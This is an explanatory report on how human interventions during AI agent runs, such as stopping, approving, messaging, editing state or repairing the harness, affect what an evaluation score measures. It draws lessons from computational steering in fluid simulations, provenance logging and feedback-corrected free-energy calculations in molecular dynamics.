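# Human interventions during AI agent runs: what a steered run measures

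## What it means to intervene in a running computation

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and reading the results. Researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring their work. People often stop, correct or redirect an agent while it works, and the score then depends on what those people did as well as on the agent. Simulation scientists had this problem long before AI agents existed. They call changing a computation while it runs "computational steering", and they have partial methods for recording such changes and allowing for them.

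### One correction in a long run

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a slow data-import program twice as fast without breaking any of its tests. The agent works in a loop. It reads the source files, times the program, edits some code, runs the tests, reads the failures and starts again. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides this kind of loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Every result goes into the text the model receives at its next step, so an early finding can shape hours of later work.

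Three hours into the run, the agent is rewriting the part of the program that reads the input files. The engineer sees from the timings that most of the delay comes from the database, and types one line telling the agent to leave the file reader alone and look at the database writes. The agent switches to the database, and three hours later the program runs three times as fast and passes every test.

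A run is one attempt at a task, from start to end, and its trajectory is the sequence of steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The log is the stored record of the run. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine. Runs can last several hours, as in the autonomous sessions Anthropic has described, in which a harness of three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) produced complete applications.

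An evaluation is a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

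A score therefore reflects two things together, even before anyone intervenes. In the engineer's run, a third party added one sentence. A grader who checks only the outcome can't detect it, since the tests pass either way. A grader who reads the log finds one line among thousands and has to decide how much of the result to attribute to it.

That line is an intervention, which is any human act that alters a run after it starts and before it ends. The engineer is the operator, the person who watches a run and may intervene. A steered run has at least one intervention, and an unaided run has none. The original request came before the run and a code review the next morning would come after it, so neither is an intervention.

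### Computational steering

The idea of steering a computation owes much to *Visualization in Scientific Computing*, a 1987 report for the US National Science Foundation, edited by Bruce McCormick, Thomas DeFanti and Maxine Brown and published in SIGGRAPH's *Computer Graphics*. At the time, most users of the national supercomputer centres ran the whole computation before making images from the numbers and recording those images on paper or film. The report's panel wrote that researchers wanted "to steer calculations in close-to-real-time", changing parameters or resolution and seeing the effects at once. In one of its examples, an astrophysicist looking at an image of a jet stream noticed a reflection that had not been apparent in the numbers, and so discovered a wrong boundary condition, the rule that fixes what happens at the edge of the simulated region. Johnson, Parker and colleagues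 at the University of Utah also argued for steering because scientists who look at their data only after everything else is finished often discover only then that an error has invalidated the results.

Mulder, van Wijk and van Liere (1998), in *A Survey of Computational Steering Environments*, defined computational steering as "the interactive control over a computational process during execution". In a steering loop, the program sends out data, the scientist looks at a picture of it and decides on a change, and the steering software passes the change to the program, which continues from its current state with the new setting. Scientists used this loop to explore a model by changing its input parameters, to try different algorithms by changing the code, and to speed up a program by changing how its work was spread over processors. Watching alone is not steering; NASA's Ames Research Center,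 in *Tools for 3D scientific visualization in computational aerodynamics*, listed "tracking", or analysing a simulation while it runs, as a separate technique.

The timing of a change matters too. In VASE, one of the first steering systems that Mulder and colleagues surveyed, the operator's script ran only when the program reached a breakpoint. In SCIRun, a system from Utah, a simulation that advanced through time applied a new boundary condition at the next pass through its loop. Operators could act at any time, but the program took up their changes only at certain points, and the same is true of coding agents today.

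Either a person or a program can steer a computation. Parker, Miller and colleagues, in *Computational Steering and the SCIRun Integrated Problem Solving Environment*, report Vetter and Schwan's distinction between human-interactive steering and algorithmic steering, in which a program monitors the computation and makes the changes. Developers of coding agents now build both. *PAUSE* (2026) reviews several automatic overseers, including LivePlan, in which a monitor with fixed rules requests corrective guidance when it detects signs such as repetition or stagnation. Such an overseer is best treated as part of the harness because anyone can run it again on another task, which is much harder to do with an engineer's judgement. Here, "intervention" refers only to human acts.

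An operator who steers a run works from outside the model, changing its inputs, its surroundings or its permission to continue. AI researchers also use "steering" for methods that shift a model's behaviour by editing its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, but this report does not use the word in that sense.

### Five kinds of intervention

It is more practical to sort interventions in agent runs by what enters the run from outside the agent than by motive. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked people why they had stepped in while an agent browsed the web for them. They gave three kinds of reasons: the agent had made an error or got stuck, it had departed from their preferences, or the website was too awkward for it. Each of these motives can lead to several different acts, and logs usually record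 the act but not the motive.

**Stopping or pausing.** An operator who stops a run for good chooses which state of the work gets scored, and nobody learns what the agent would have done next. A pause adds a delay and sometimes leaves an action half-finished. According to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), designers can have the system abort the current step at once, finish it first, or roll it back. Pausing a simulation is nearly harmless. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which a user types requests to pause a live fluid simulation or advance it by fifty iterations, and the solver's own inputs stay the same. An agent's surroundings, however, can change during a pause. A web session may expire, or a colleague may edit the same file.

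**Approving or rejecting a proposed action.** The harness holds an action until the operator allows or refuses it, and that decision becomes an input to the run. A refusal blocks the action and often includes a reason. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, for example, lets users attach feedback when they reject a request. Approvals are harder to interpret. A run with forty approvals and no refusals may match an unaided run step for step, even though the operator would have blocked a request to delete the customer database. If the score counts harmful actions, it therefore partly reflects the operator's screening, even in runs where the operator refused nothing.

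**Sending information or a new instruction.** A message to a running agent can carry part of the task or part of the solution. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied messages that carry part of the task. They sorted them into additions, which supply a missing requirement, revisions, which correct a mistaken request, and retractions, which withdraw a detail. They wrote each message so that an agent needed it to reach the right answer. When they scored runs without the message against the user's final request, most models almost never succeeded on the revision tasks, because nobody had told those agents what the user wanted. The engineer's line about the database carries part of the solution. It left the task unchanged and gave the agent a diagnosis that it had not reached in three hours. Both kinds of message arrive as text from the user, so only their content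 distinguishes them.

An operator can edit the agent's files, memory or history, which changes the state from which the agent continues. The edit may add finished work, as when a person repairs a line of code, or takes over the browser to fill in a form and then hands it back. It may also remove something. Anthropic gives Claude Code users a menu for rewinding the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point, and for replacing a stretch of the conversation with a summary. If the user rewinds only the conversation, the agent works among files that its history no longer accounts for, and it may lose the evidence of a failed attempt. If the user rewinds only the code, the history still includes edits that have been undone, so the agent may keep the lesson of a failed attempt without the damage. These interventions are also easy to miss afterwards, because Claude Code's checkpoints (saved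 states the user can return to) normally leave out changes that a person makes to files outside the tool.

**Repairing the harness or infrastructure** can include restarting a crashed server, renewing an expired password, raising a time limit or fixing a broken tool. This gives the agent a working environment and often extra time. Many operators would not consider this help, and it isn't if the repair only restores what the task promised at the start. Adding a tool or a larger budget does count as help, because harness design substantially affects how well long-running coding agents do, as Anthropic has found. The extreme case is changing the model during a run, since the score then can't be attributed to either model alone. In Claude Code, a user can switch models in the middle of a piece of work, and the new model takes over from the next request, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.

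An intervention can belong to more than one category. A person who solves a captcha for an agent both takes over the browser and removes a fault in the environment, and a complete log would record both.

### Mid-run controls in current coding agents

Several coding agents now accept typed input while they work, and their developers document when that input reaches the model. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the agent at once and cancels the tool call in progress. If the user instead types a correction and presses Enter, the agent keeps running and reads the message after its current tool calls finish, before its next step. Users can also run a command themselves by typing an exclamation mark in front of it, which adds the command and its output to the conversation.

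OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes two keys for sending instructions to the company's coding agent during a turn, which is the agent's work on the user's latest prompt. Enter adds the instructions to the current turn, and Tab saves them for the next one. Pressing Escape twice lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes the same choice between immediate and delayed delivery, with immediate delivery as the default. GitHub's toolkit for building agents also has both modes but delays messages by default. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* explains that an immediate message enters the conversation as a new user message just before the next model call, and warns that sending several in quick succession can make the agent's work worse.

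GitHub also recommends immediate delivery when the agent is on the wrong path or about to make a mistake. Users who follow this sensible advice will intervene mostly in runs that are already going wrong, so their steered runs will differ from their unaided ones before the first correction arrives.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* documents a similar control in the GPT-6 family of models for developers who build their own agents. A steering message does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. If it cuts a response short, the system marks the response as incomplete, with "steered" as the reason. If the response finishes first, it keeps its "completed" status even though a steered continuation may follow, so a search for the "steered" label will miss some interventions. Queued messages exist only on the live connection, and OpenAI tells developers to keep their own record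 of what they send.

### What the outcome measures

Model outputs vary, so two unaided runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, but their average result estimates how often this model in this harness succeeds at the task. In a steered run, the human is a second source of actions. Guo and colleagues write a run as one sequence, a₁, a₂, …, a_T, in which either the agent or the human takes each step and each follows its own policy. The human's policy is the intervention policy, the written or tacit rule for when and how an operator intervenes.

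*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation for the consequence. Let Y(π) be the outcome of a run in which the intervention policy π applies throughout, and let π₀ be the policy of never intervening. An unaided run gives one observation of Y(π₀), and the engineer's run gives one observation of Y(π). In the engineer's run, π is whatever would have made that engineer speak up or stay silent at each moment of those six hours, and nobody recorded it.

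A grader also cannot recover Y(π₀) by deleting the engineer's sentence from the log. Sawarni and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the later states of the run, the agent's later actions and the later occasions for intervening. Everything after the third hour therefore depends on the engineer's sentence.

It also matters that the engineer was responding to the run. Zou and colleagues sent their messages at a fixed point, by default after 60 per cent of the length of an earlier run without the message, whatever the agent was doing. A message sent on a schedule is part of the test, and every agent can receive it under the same conditions. An engineer who reads the screen adapts the help to the run, and another engineer would handle the same run differently. Guo and colleagues found such differences among just twenty participants, some of whom rarely intervened, while others stepped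 in late and kept control to the end.

The engineer's six hours could therefore be evidence about the agent alone, about the agent together with this particular engineer, or about the agent under a rule for intervening that someone else could apply again. These are different quantities, and one passing test suite is compatible with very different values of each. What does the outcome measure if an operator acts on what a run shows?

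## How simulation scientists record, replay and branch steered runs

Simulation scientists can work out what an intervention did more easily than people running AI agents can, because they can save the complete state of a running program in a file and return to it. They can go back to the moment before a change and let the program continue without it. By 2003, physicists at University College London had the tools to do this with LB3D, a program that simulates mixtures of fluids such as oil, water and detergent. They had connected it to a steering library from RealityGrid, a project for simulating materials on linked supercomputers.

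### How an operator changes a running simulation

LB3D represents the fluid as a three-dimensional lattice and stores, for each site, how much of each substance is moving in each of a small set of directions. In one timestep, the substances at every site collide, which shifts them towards a local equilibrium, and then move on to neighbouring sites. Numbers called coupling constants set how strongly the substances attract or repel one another. If s_t is the state of the lattice after t timesteps and p_t is the set of parameters in force, each step has the form

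s_{t+1} = F(s_t, p_t),

where F stands for the program's fixed rules. An operator steers the run by changing p_t.

In *Steering in computational science*, Chin, Harting and colleagues list what a program needs before anyone can steer it. Its main loop must contain a "breakpoint", a place where the program can report its current parameters, accept new values, output data for visualization, and save a checkpoint or restart from one. In LB3D the breakpoint falls between timesteps, when every lattice site has finished the same step. A change partway through a step could leave some sites computed with the old setting and others with the new one.

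The library passes each request to the program, whose own code carries it out, so scientists could choose how much steering to support. LB3D's operators could change the coupling constants, the fluid densities, the relaxation times (which set how quickly collisions bring the fluid to equilibrium) and how often the program wrote data to disk. The number of steering actions in an LB3D run is a poor guide to how much the operator changed the physics, because a new coupling constant alters every later state of the fluid while writing data more often has no effect on it.

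The operator worked from a separate program, the steering client. In the runs that Chin and colleagues report, the simulation used 64 processors in Manchester while the client ran on a workstation in London. The client could attach to the simulation, pause, resume or stop it, and detach. Its designers ensured that attaching and detaching did not change the simulation's state, so an operator who only watched had no effect on the result. They also tried to ensure that a lost connection would not waste computing time.

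Any comparison between a run and its continuation from a checkpoint assumes that restarting changes nothing by itself. Harting, Chin and colleagues report in *Large-scale lattice Boltzmann simulations of complex fluids* that they could move an LB3D checkpoint to a computer with a different number of processors, or a different design, and continue the run there without affecting the output.

### Repeating a steered run without the operator

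LB3D also logged steering actions and could replay them. In *Large-scale grid-enabled lattice-Boltzmann simulations of complex fluid flow in porous media*, Harting, Venturoli and Coveney describe the purpose as reproducing the data from a steered simulation without human intervention. This works because the log supplies the sequence of parameter changes and, as the equation above shows, the program's rules give the same next state whenever they start from the same state and parameters. A second scientist can repeat the whole run without knowing why the operator made the changes.

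Harting and colleagues could also use the same feature as an "auto-steerer", starting several simulations from different input files and having the program steer them all in the same way. They suggest using this to study how a change of parameters affects a simulation that has already evolved for a given number of timesteps. They also mention that if a manually steered run has shown that nothing interesting happens early on, the auto-steerer can make later runs write less data during that period.

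However, a run that applies a log to new starting conditions measures something different from the original run. The original operator looked at the fluid before deciding, so p_t depended on s_t, but in an auto-steered run p_t depends only on the clock. Suppose the operator raised a coupling constant at step 11,000 because the two fluids had begun to separate. If another mixture were still fully mixed at that step, the same operator would wait, but the auto-steerer would make the change anyway.

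Replay therefore turns an intervention policy into a fixed schedule, like the timed messages that Zou and colleagues sent to agents. It does not show how well the operator's judgement would have worked on the other mixtures.

### Going back and branching

Operators can also return to a checkpoint and continue with different settings. Chin and colleagues did this with a mixture of water and surfactant, a detergent-like substance whose molecules have one end that attracts water and one that repels it. They began with a random mixture and a coupling of −0.003 between surfactant molecules. After 10,000 timesteps the surfactant had formed small spheres, called micelles, and little more seemed to be happening. They went back to step 5,000, changed the coupling to −0.002 and ran on to step 15,000, where the micelles were clearer. Then they returned to step 5,000 and set the coupling to −0.005. By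 step 10,000 this branch had produced flat layers.

The three paths used about 25,000 timesteps in total, which Chin and colleagues compare with 45,000 for three conventional runs of 15,000 steps each. Branching accounts for only half of this saving, 10,000 steps, because it let the three paths share their first 5,000. Stopping two of the paths at step 10,000 saved the other 10,000.

For studying the effect of an intervention, the shared history matters more than the computation it saves. All three paths passed through the same state at step 5,000, so each is a control for the others, and the coupling constant must account for the difference between spheres and layers. The experiment does not show whether a coupling of −0.005 from the start would have given the same layers, because the first 5,000 steps ran at −0.003.

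Chin and colleagues warn that many physical systems respond slowly, so the state just after a change may be misleading. Many also show hysteresis, so their properties under given settings depend on how the system reached those settings. They call it "imperative" to find out whether a simulation has hysteresis before steering it, and to work out how steering may then affect the analysis.

Another of their runs shows the slow response. They gradually raised the coupling between two fluids from 0.001, which is too weak to separate them, to 0.01, and the fluids had fully separated by about step 24,000. From step 25,000 they gradually lowered the coupling to a minimum of −0.001, and the fluids were nearly mixed by step 29,000. Someone who looked at the run between those steps could have found the fluids partly separated at a coupling that never separates them.

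In *Design and Optimisation of an Efficient HDF5 I/O Kernel*, Ertl, Frisch and Mundani (2018) built branching into the output file of another fluid code and called it "time reversible steering". Their program saves snapshots at intervals the user chooses. Each snapshot contains the values in every cell, the grid layout and the boundary conditions. A user can view any earlier snapshot, reload it, change something and continue. The program writes the new path to a separate branching file and keeps the original path.

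In their first example, Ertl and colleagues simulated two seconds of fluid flowing along a channel past a cylinder, with whirls forming behind it. They then went back to the one-second mark and continued from there twice, once with the cylinder moved and once with a second obstacle added. Their other example is the air in an operating theatre, where the designer wants the flow to carry germs away from the patient. They simulated 50 seconds, reloaded the state at 20 seconds, made the lamps 50 degrees hotter and continued to 50 seconds again. The first 20 seconds had taken about 24 hours to compute and the remaining 30 seconds took 12 hours, so the branch needed about a third of the computing time of a full run.

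The shortcut suits this case because the air settles into a steady flow and the early part of the calculation takes the most computing time. It is valid only if the steady flow does not depend on the lamps' earlier temperature. Ertl and colleagues do not report a full run with the lamps hot from the beginning, which would have tested this.

They report that the method's overhead was too large for full-sized production runs on the leading machines of the time, and they recommend using it to try out changes on a reduced problem and discard the less promising ones. They describe no log of steering commands, so a later reader could compare the snapshots of two branches and find that an obstacle had moved, but would have to look elsewhere to learn who moved it and why.

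### The sedimentation study

*Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (Souza, Silva and colleagues, 2019) contains the fullest record of steering. The team worked with a program that simulates how sediment settles out of moving water, a problem of interest to the oil industry. The program has more than 70 parameters and can run for weeks. It checks its settings file at every timestep, so a user can steer it by editing the file. *Provenance of Dynamic Adaptations in User-steered Dataflows*, by Souza and Mattoso, describes an earlier simulation of this kind in which a user made several changes and lost track of them.

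Souza and colleagues wrote a tool called DfAdapter that stores the following for each change of a parameter:

- the old and new values;
- the person who made the change;
- the time, and the step the simulation had reached;
- the computing tasks that were running at that moment;
- optionally, a note from the user.

The database links these entries to the simulation's own measurements. It follows PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, and so treats a new parameter value as a revision of the old one. In Souza and Mattoso's version of the model, if a user undoes a change, the database can also link the rollback to the action that prompted it. If a user removes input data during a run, the database keeps the entry but treats it as deleted. Users can record the reason for a change only in the optional note.

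In a small test on a workstation, one user made six changes. Souza and colleagues then queried the database for averages over the ten iterations before and after each change. The linear solver is the part of the program that solves large sets of equations by repeated approximation, and the mesh is the grid of elements that the program divides the water into.

| Step | Change | Time in seconds, before → after | Linear solver iterations, before → after | Mesh elements, before → after |
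|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,401 | Initial solver tolerance, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 17.3 → 18.5 | 2,030 → 2,000 | 5,320 → 5,380 |
| 1,474 | Minimum solver tolerance, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 16.9 → 18.1 | 2,050 → 2,030 | 5,440 → 5,410 |
| 1,484 | Initial solver tolerance, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 17.4 → 13.2 | 2,020 → 1,540 | 5,450 → 5,430 |
| 1,755 | Maximum solver iterations, 500 to 300 | 12.7 → 9.6 | 1,490 → 1,010 | 5,510 → 5,490 |
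| 10,061 | Mesh adaptation fraction, 0.01 to 0.05 | 14.4 → 14.8 | 1,060 → 1,010 | 6,280 → 5,580 |
| 10,128 | Maximum solver iterations, 300 to 200 | 15.6 → 11.2 | 647 → 445 | 5,720 → 5,620 |

Souza and colleagues single out the changes at steps 1,484, 1,755 and 10,128 as the ones that affected time and solver iterations. This is believable, mainly because we know how such changes work. A looser tolerance lets the solver accept a rougher answer, and a lower iteration limit forces it to stop sooner.

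The averages alone would be weaker evidence, because the simulation also changed between interventions. The solver needed an average of 1,010 iterations after the change at step 10,061 but 647 just before the change at step 10,128, although nobody changed a parameter in between. That fall of 36 per cent is larger than the 31 per cent fall at step 10,128. It may be a delayed effect of the new mesh setting, which a window of ten iterations would miss, or the flow may have become easier to compute. Another difficulty is that the changes at steps 1,474 and 1,484 came so close together that almost the same ten iterations serve as "after" for one and "before" for the other.

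The study's headline figure, an estimated 37 per cent saving in time, comes from a much larger simulation on 480 processor cores. The number of mesh elements was rising towards the point where the program would run out of memory, so the user changed the solver's parameters to reduce it. The average number of elements fell from 2.4 million to 1.7 million, and the solver's time per iteration fell from 3.82 to 2.21 minutes. The simulation finished in about 17 days. Souza and colleagues estimate that it would otherwise have taken about 27.

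Only the 17 days come from a completed run. Souza and colleagues estimated the 27 days by assuming that every iteration would have taken as long as the average before the changes, even though the mesh had been growing. They ran no unsteered control, and they say an unsteered run would probably have crashed before it finished. The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical run on a machine with enough memory, not how long the same job would have taken without the user.

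This design can support the claim that the user made certain changes at certain steps, that the simulation needed less computing time soon afterwards, and that it ran to completion. It can't establish precisely how much computing time the changes saved or whether they affected the predicted sediment. Souza and colleagues state that one change in the small test preserved the simulation's accuracy, but they report no measurement of that accuracy, and looser tolerances can increase numerical error. A branch from a checkpoint just before the user's first change would have provided a control, but it would have taken many more days on 480 cores.

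Saving the steering data took only 2.44 seconds over the 17 days. Checking the settings file at every step added 0.03 per cent to the running time, and recording the simulation's progress added 0.3 per cent. Extracting scientific measurements from the output files added the most, 1.49 per cent, but users might want those measurements even if nobody steered the run.

### How far this work measures the effects of steering

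These studies only partly track how steering shifts results. Their methods would allow fuller tracking, but the researchers mostly had other aims.

Few steering systems even recorded users' actions. Souza and colleagues found no earlier system that did, and they listed RealityGrid among those that did not. That may be correct for the RealityGrid library, but LB3D's own code was logging and replaying steering actions by 2003. LB3D's log allowed a run to be repeated, while Souza and colleagues' database lets a user look up who changed what and how the simulation behaved around that time.

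Scientists steered simulations mainly to save computer time and find interesting behaviour. Before they had steering, Chin and colleagues searched for useful settings by launching many simulations at once. One search used about 30,000 processor hours and produced 300 gigabytes of data, and the analysis went on for months. Harting and colleagues wanted to "joystick" through the possible settings instead, because they had found only the human eye reliable for spotting interesting structures.

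Any distortion from steering hardly matters for that purpose, because a scientist who finds a promising setting can run a new simulation with that setting fixed from the start and draw conclusions from the new run. People who evaluate agents often skip this step and cite the steered run itself.

Two University of Georgia theses examine steering mechanisms for programs spread over many processes, where a change must reach every process consistently. Guo (2002) compared methods by their lag and their "perturbation", meaning how much steering disturbs the running program. Miller (2002), in *An Optimistic Approach to Computational Steering*, warned that making all the processes synchronise before each change can cause considerable perturbation. Both measures concern how the program executes, so a method could score well on them even if the operator's choices completely changed the scientific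 result.

Later work has made steering easier to add to existing programs. *Bridging Gaps in Simulation Analysis through a General Purpose, Bidirectional Steering Interface* (Sewell, Fytanidis and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that pauses a simulation and lets a scientist type commands in a terminal or a notebook. In the first example, the program checks its stability after each timestep and emails the scientist if something is wrong. The scientist goes back to the last stable checkpoint, chooses smaller timesteps and resumes the simulation. The paper does not describe a log of these commands, although a notebook would normally keep them.

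Their other example comes closer to measuring an effect. They simulated wind around a real tree, represented as a cloud of points, to find how few points would still give an accurate flow. Every 6,000 timesteps they changed the number of points and compared the wind speed behind the tree with that in the most detailed case. To avoid a restart, which took 2.5 minutes in a 57.5-minute run, they started each new setting from the flow left by a more detailed one. The settings therefore had different starting conditions, which Chin and colleagues had warned about. The old flow may well have cleared within 6,000 timesteps, but Sewell and colleagues report no fresh start at the reduced settings to confirm it.

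## When the effect of steering can be removed from a result

Chin and colleagues had to rerun a fluid simulation from a checkpoint to find out what steering had changed. Biophysicists who pull on simulated molecules can sometimes use a calculation instead. They force a molecule to change shape much faster than it would on its own, measure the work this takes over repeated pulls, and derive a quantity that does not depend on how they pulled. The calculation is exact only under conditions that a steered agent run mostly does not meet.

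### Pulling a molecule on a fixed schedule

A molecular dynamics simulation calculates how every atom in a molecule moves under the forces acting on it. Park and Schulten (2004) noted in *Calculating potentials of mean force from steered molecular dynamics simulations* that such simulations then covered only nanoseconds, which is usually too short to see a protein unfold or a drug leave its target. Steered molecular dynamics speeds up the change by attaching an imaginary spring to part of the molecule and moving the other end of the spring along a set path. No person intervenes during the run, but the pulling still distorts the result, because fast pulling wastes energy as heat and so takes more work than slow pulling.

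Scientists want to know the free-energy difference, ΔF, between the start and end of the path. This is the average work an infinitely slow pull would take at constant temperature. It depends only on the two end points and determines, for example, how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

Jarzynski, in *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences*, proved that fast pulls contain the same information:

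⟨e^{−W/kT}⟩ = e^{−ΔF/kT}

Here W is the work done in one pull, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion. The angle brackets mean the average over many pulls. Before each pull, the molecule must settle into equilibrium at temperature T. The work still varies from pull to pull because the atoms start in different positions and move differently.

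A plain average of W would be too high because it includes the wasted energy. The exponential gives far more weight to the pulls that took little work, which cancels the waste exactly at any pulling speed.

If the work values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the equality reduces to

ΔF = ⟨W⟩ − σ²/(2kT),

where σ² is the variance of the work. Suppose the mean work is 10 kT and the variance is 8 (kT)². Then ΔF = 10 kT − 4 kT = 6 kT, and the other 4 kT is the average energy wasted by pulling too fast. Park and Schulten showed that a stiff spring produces a bell curve at any pulling speed, so scientists can arrange for this simpler formula to apply.

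The simpler formula also needs fewer pulls. In the example, the exponential average depends most on pulls that took about 2 kT of work, and only about one pull in 430 takes that little. Someone with ten pulls would probably see no such pull, but could still make a rough estimate of the mean and variance.

Park, Khalili-Araghi and colleagues (2003) measured how much this matters in *Free energy calculation from steered molecular dynamics simulations using Jarzynski's equality* by stretching deca-alanine, a chain of ten amino acids that coils into a helix. A very slow pull lasting 200 nanoseconds wasted almost no energy and gave a reference value of 21.4 kilocalories per mole for the change in free energy. They then made 100 pulls at each of two higher speeds and analysed them in groups of ten.

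At 100 times the slow speed, the wasted work reached 4.5 kT, and both formulas came reasonably close to the reference. At 1,000 times the slow speed, it reached 31.3 kT. All 100 pulls took between 35 and 50 kilocalories per mole, so none came near the true value, and the exponential average was far off. The groups of ten still agreed fairly well with one another, so a scientist without the reference value could have mistaken this for accuracy. The bell-curve formula gave the best estimate at both speeds.

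Biophysicists still use the equality. For instance, *Free energy profile computations for force-induced melting of a short B-DNA* (2026) applies it to a simulated piece of DNA, 12 base pairs long, held at one end and pulled apart at the other.

### Why the schedule must not depend on the run

Jarzynski's result requires the path and speed to be the same in every pull. Park and Schulten's version of the proof shows why. It divides the pull into tiny steps. In each step, the spring moves while the atoms stay still, and then the atoms move while the spring stays still. While the spring is still, the atoms' random motion leaves the equilibrium distribution for that spring position unchanged, so the terms for successive steps cancel until only the start and end points remain.

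If an operator looks at the atoms before choosing the next spring position, different arrangements of atoms lead to different spring positions. No single equilibrium distribution then applies to the step, and the terms no longer cancel. An operator who pulls only after the molecule has loosened by chance will record low values of W, and the exponential average would then underestimate ΔF.

The schedule can be arbitrarily irregular. A person could pull one molecule by hand, save the movements, and replay them on fresh copies, much as LB3D replayed its steering log. The equality would not hold for the original pull, but it would hold for the copies, because their motion had no influence on the schedule.

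### Correcting for an operator who reacts

Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Generalized Jarzynski Equality under Nonequilibrium Feedback Control*, worked out what to add when the operator does react. In their setting the operator measures the system once during the run, gets an outcome y, and chooses the rest of the schedule accordingly. The equality becomes

⟨e^{−(W−ΔF)/kT − I}⟩ = 1, with I = ln[P(y|x)/P(y)].

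P(y|x) is the probability of getting outcome y when the system is really in state x, and P(y) is the probability of getting y overall. The average of I is the information that the measurement gives about the state. If the outcome has nothing to do with the state, I is zero and Jarzynski's equality returns. It follows that

⟨W⟩ ≥ ΔF − kT⟨I⟩.

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. In the units of this formula, one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, so it allows the mean work to be at most 0.69 kT below the free-energy difference, ΔF. If ΔF = 6 kT, the mean work can't fall below 5.31 kT. If the measurement is wrong one time in ten, the average information drops to 0.37 and the limit rises to 5.63 kT.

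This limit is measured from ΔF, so the operator's total saving can be much larger. The fixed schedule in the earlier example took 10 kT on average, so an operator with one bit might in principle save 4.69 kT, mostly by avoiding waste.

An operator may also learn something without using it. Sagawa and Ueda therefore give a second version, in which the average of e^{−(W−ΔF)/kT} equals γ, a number that reflects how well the operator used the information. This number is 1 without feedback and 2 when the operator gets one error-free bit and uses it perfectly. If γ is 2, a scientist who overlooked the operator and applied Jarzynski's formula would get a ΔF of 5.31 kT instead of 6 kT.

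You might not be able to tell from the mean work that an operator intervened. Sagawa and Ueda describe a particle that an operator moves in response to its position. If the position measurement is noisy enough, the mean work stays above the free-energy difference ΔF, as it would without an operator, but Jarzynski's equality fails.

Scientists can measure γ by running the schedules backwards, without reacting to what happens, and counting how often the original outcome recurs. Rico-Pasto, Schmitt and colleagues (2021) did this in *Dissipation reduction and information-to-measurement conversion in DNA pulling experiments with feedback protocols*, using a laser trap to pull on a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, until it opened. In one version, the apparatus checked at a set point whether the hairpin was already open and, if it was, increased the force at 17 piconewtons per second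 instead of 4.

With a correction taken from separate reverse pulls, the measurements fitted the theory, but the details of the correction mattered. In another version, which monitored the hairpin every millisecond, Rico-Pasto and colleagues also combined the reverse pulls without the proper weights, and a plot that should have had a slope of 1 had a slope of about 0.08.

Intervening in a process can make it run better without making it a better measurement. Each version of the feedback slightly reduced the wasted work, but only a strategy that combined them improved the estimate of the free energy.

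In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control*, Sagawa and Ueda (2011) extended the theory to several measurements in one run, which is closer to what an operator does over several hours. But Rico-Pasto and colleagues had a one-sentence rule for reacting, which a machine applied identically every time, and few human operators have such a rule.

### A person pulling by hand

In interactive molecular dynamics, a person pulls on a simulated molecule while watching it. *Free energy along drug-protein binding pathways interactively sampled in virtual reality* (Deeks, Zinovjev and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher wearing a headset who pulled benzamidine, a small molecule, out of a pocket in the protein trypsin along seven different paths within an hour. During the seventh, the researcher noticed a groove in the protein's surface and decided to follow it.

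The software could in principle report the force on every atom. According to *Interactive Molecular Dynamics*, the documentation for narupatools, a set of tools for such simulations, the software calculates the force with a formula and divides it among the selected atoms in proportion to their mass. But nobody had a rule for how the researcher reacted to the picture.

Deeks and colleagues treated each hand-steered path as a guess and ran 56 new simulations along it, each held near one point of the path with no person involved. They used these simulations to calculate how the free energy changed along the path, instead of trying to correct the hand-steered runs.

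This removed the researcher's influence from some results but not from others. The energy difference between the bound and free states agreed to within a few kilocalories per mole across all seven paths, as it should, because only the energy barriers between those states depend on the path. On the second path, the researcher had accidentally pushed the molecule against an unfavourable part of the protein, and the new simulations reproduced the resulting spike in energy. When Deeks and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the seventh path, it found intermediate states about 7 kilocalories per mole lower in energy than any the researcher had visited.

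The paths agreed on a calculated binding energy of −22.5 kilocalories per mole, but experiments give −6.2. Deeks and colleagues had expected a large error because they simplified the water and restrained the protein. They advise using the method only to compare paths.

### What carries over to AI agents

Sagawa and Ueda's result is a theorem about physical systems in contact with a heat bath. It is only an analogy for agents, which have no equivalent of kT or work. The analogy is useful because it identifies the conditions that allow a correction: known dynamics, a complete saved state, a recorded action of known size, and a target quantity defined independently of the steering.

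**Known dynamics.** Jarzynski's equality averages over the random motion of molecules, so the random sampling in a language model is not the main obstacle to removing the effect of steering. The equality works because physics links the work done in each pull to the weight that pull should get. This link is exact in simulations, where Jarzynski showed that the equality holds for standard methods of imitating a heat bath.

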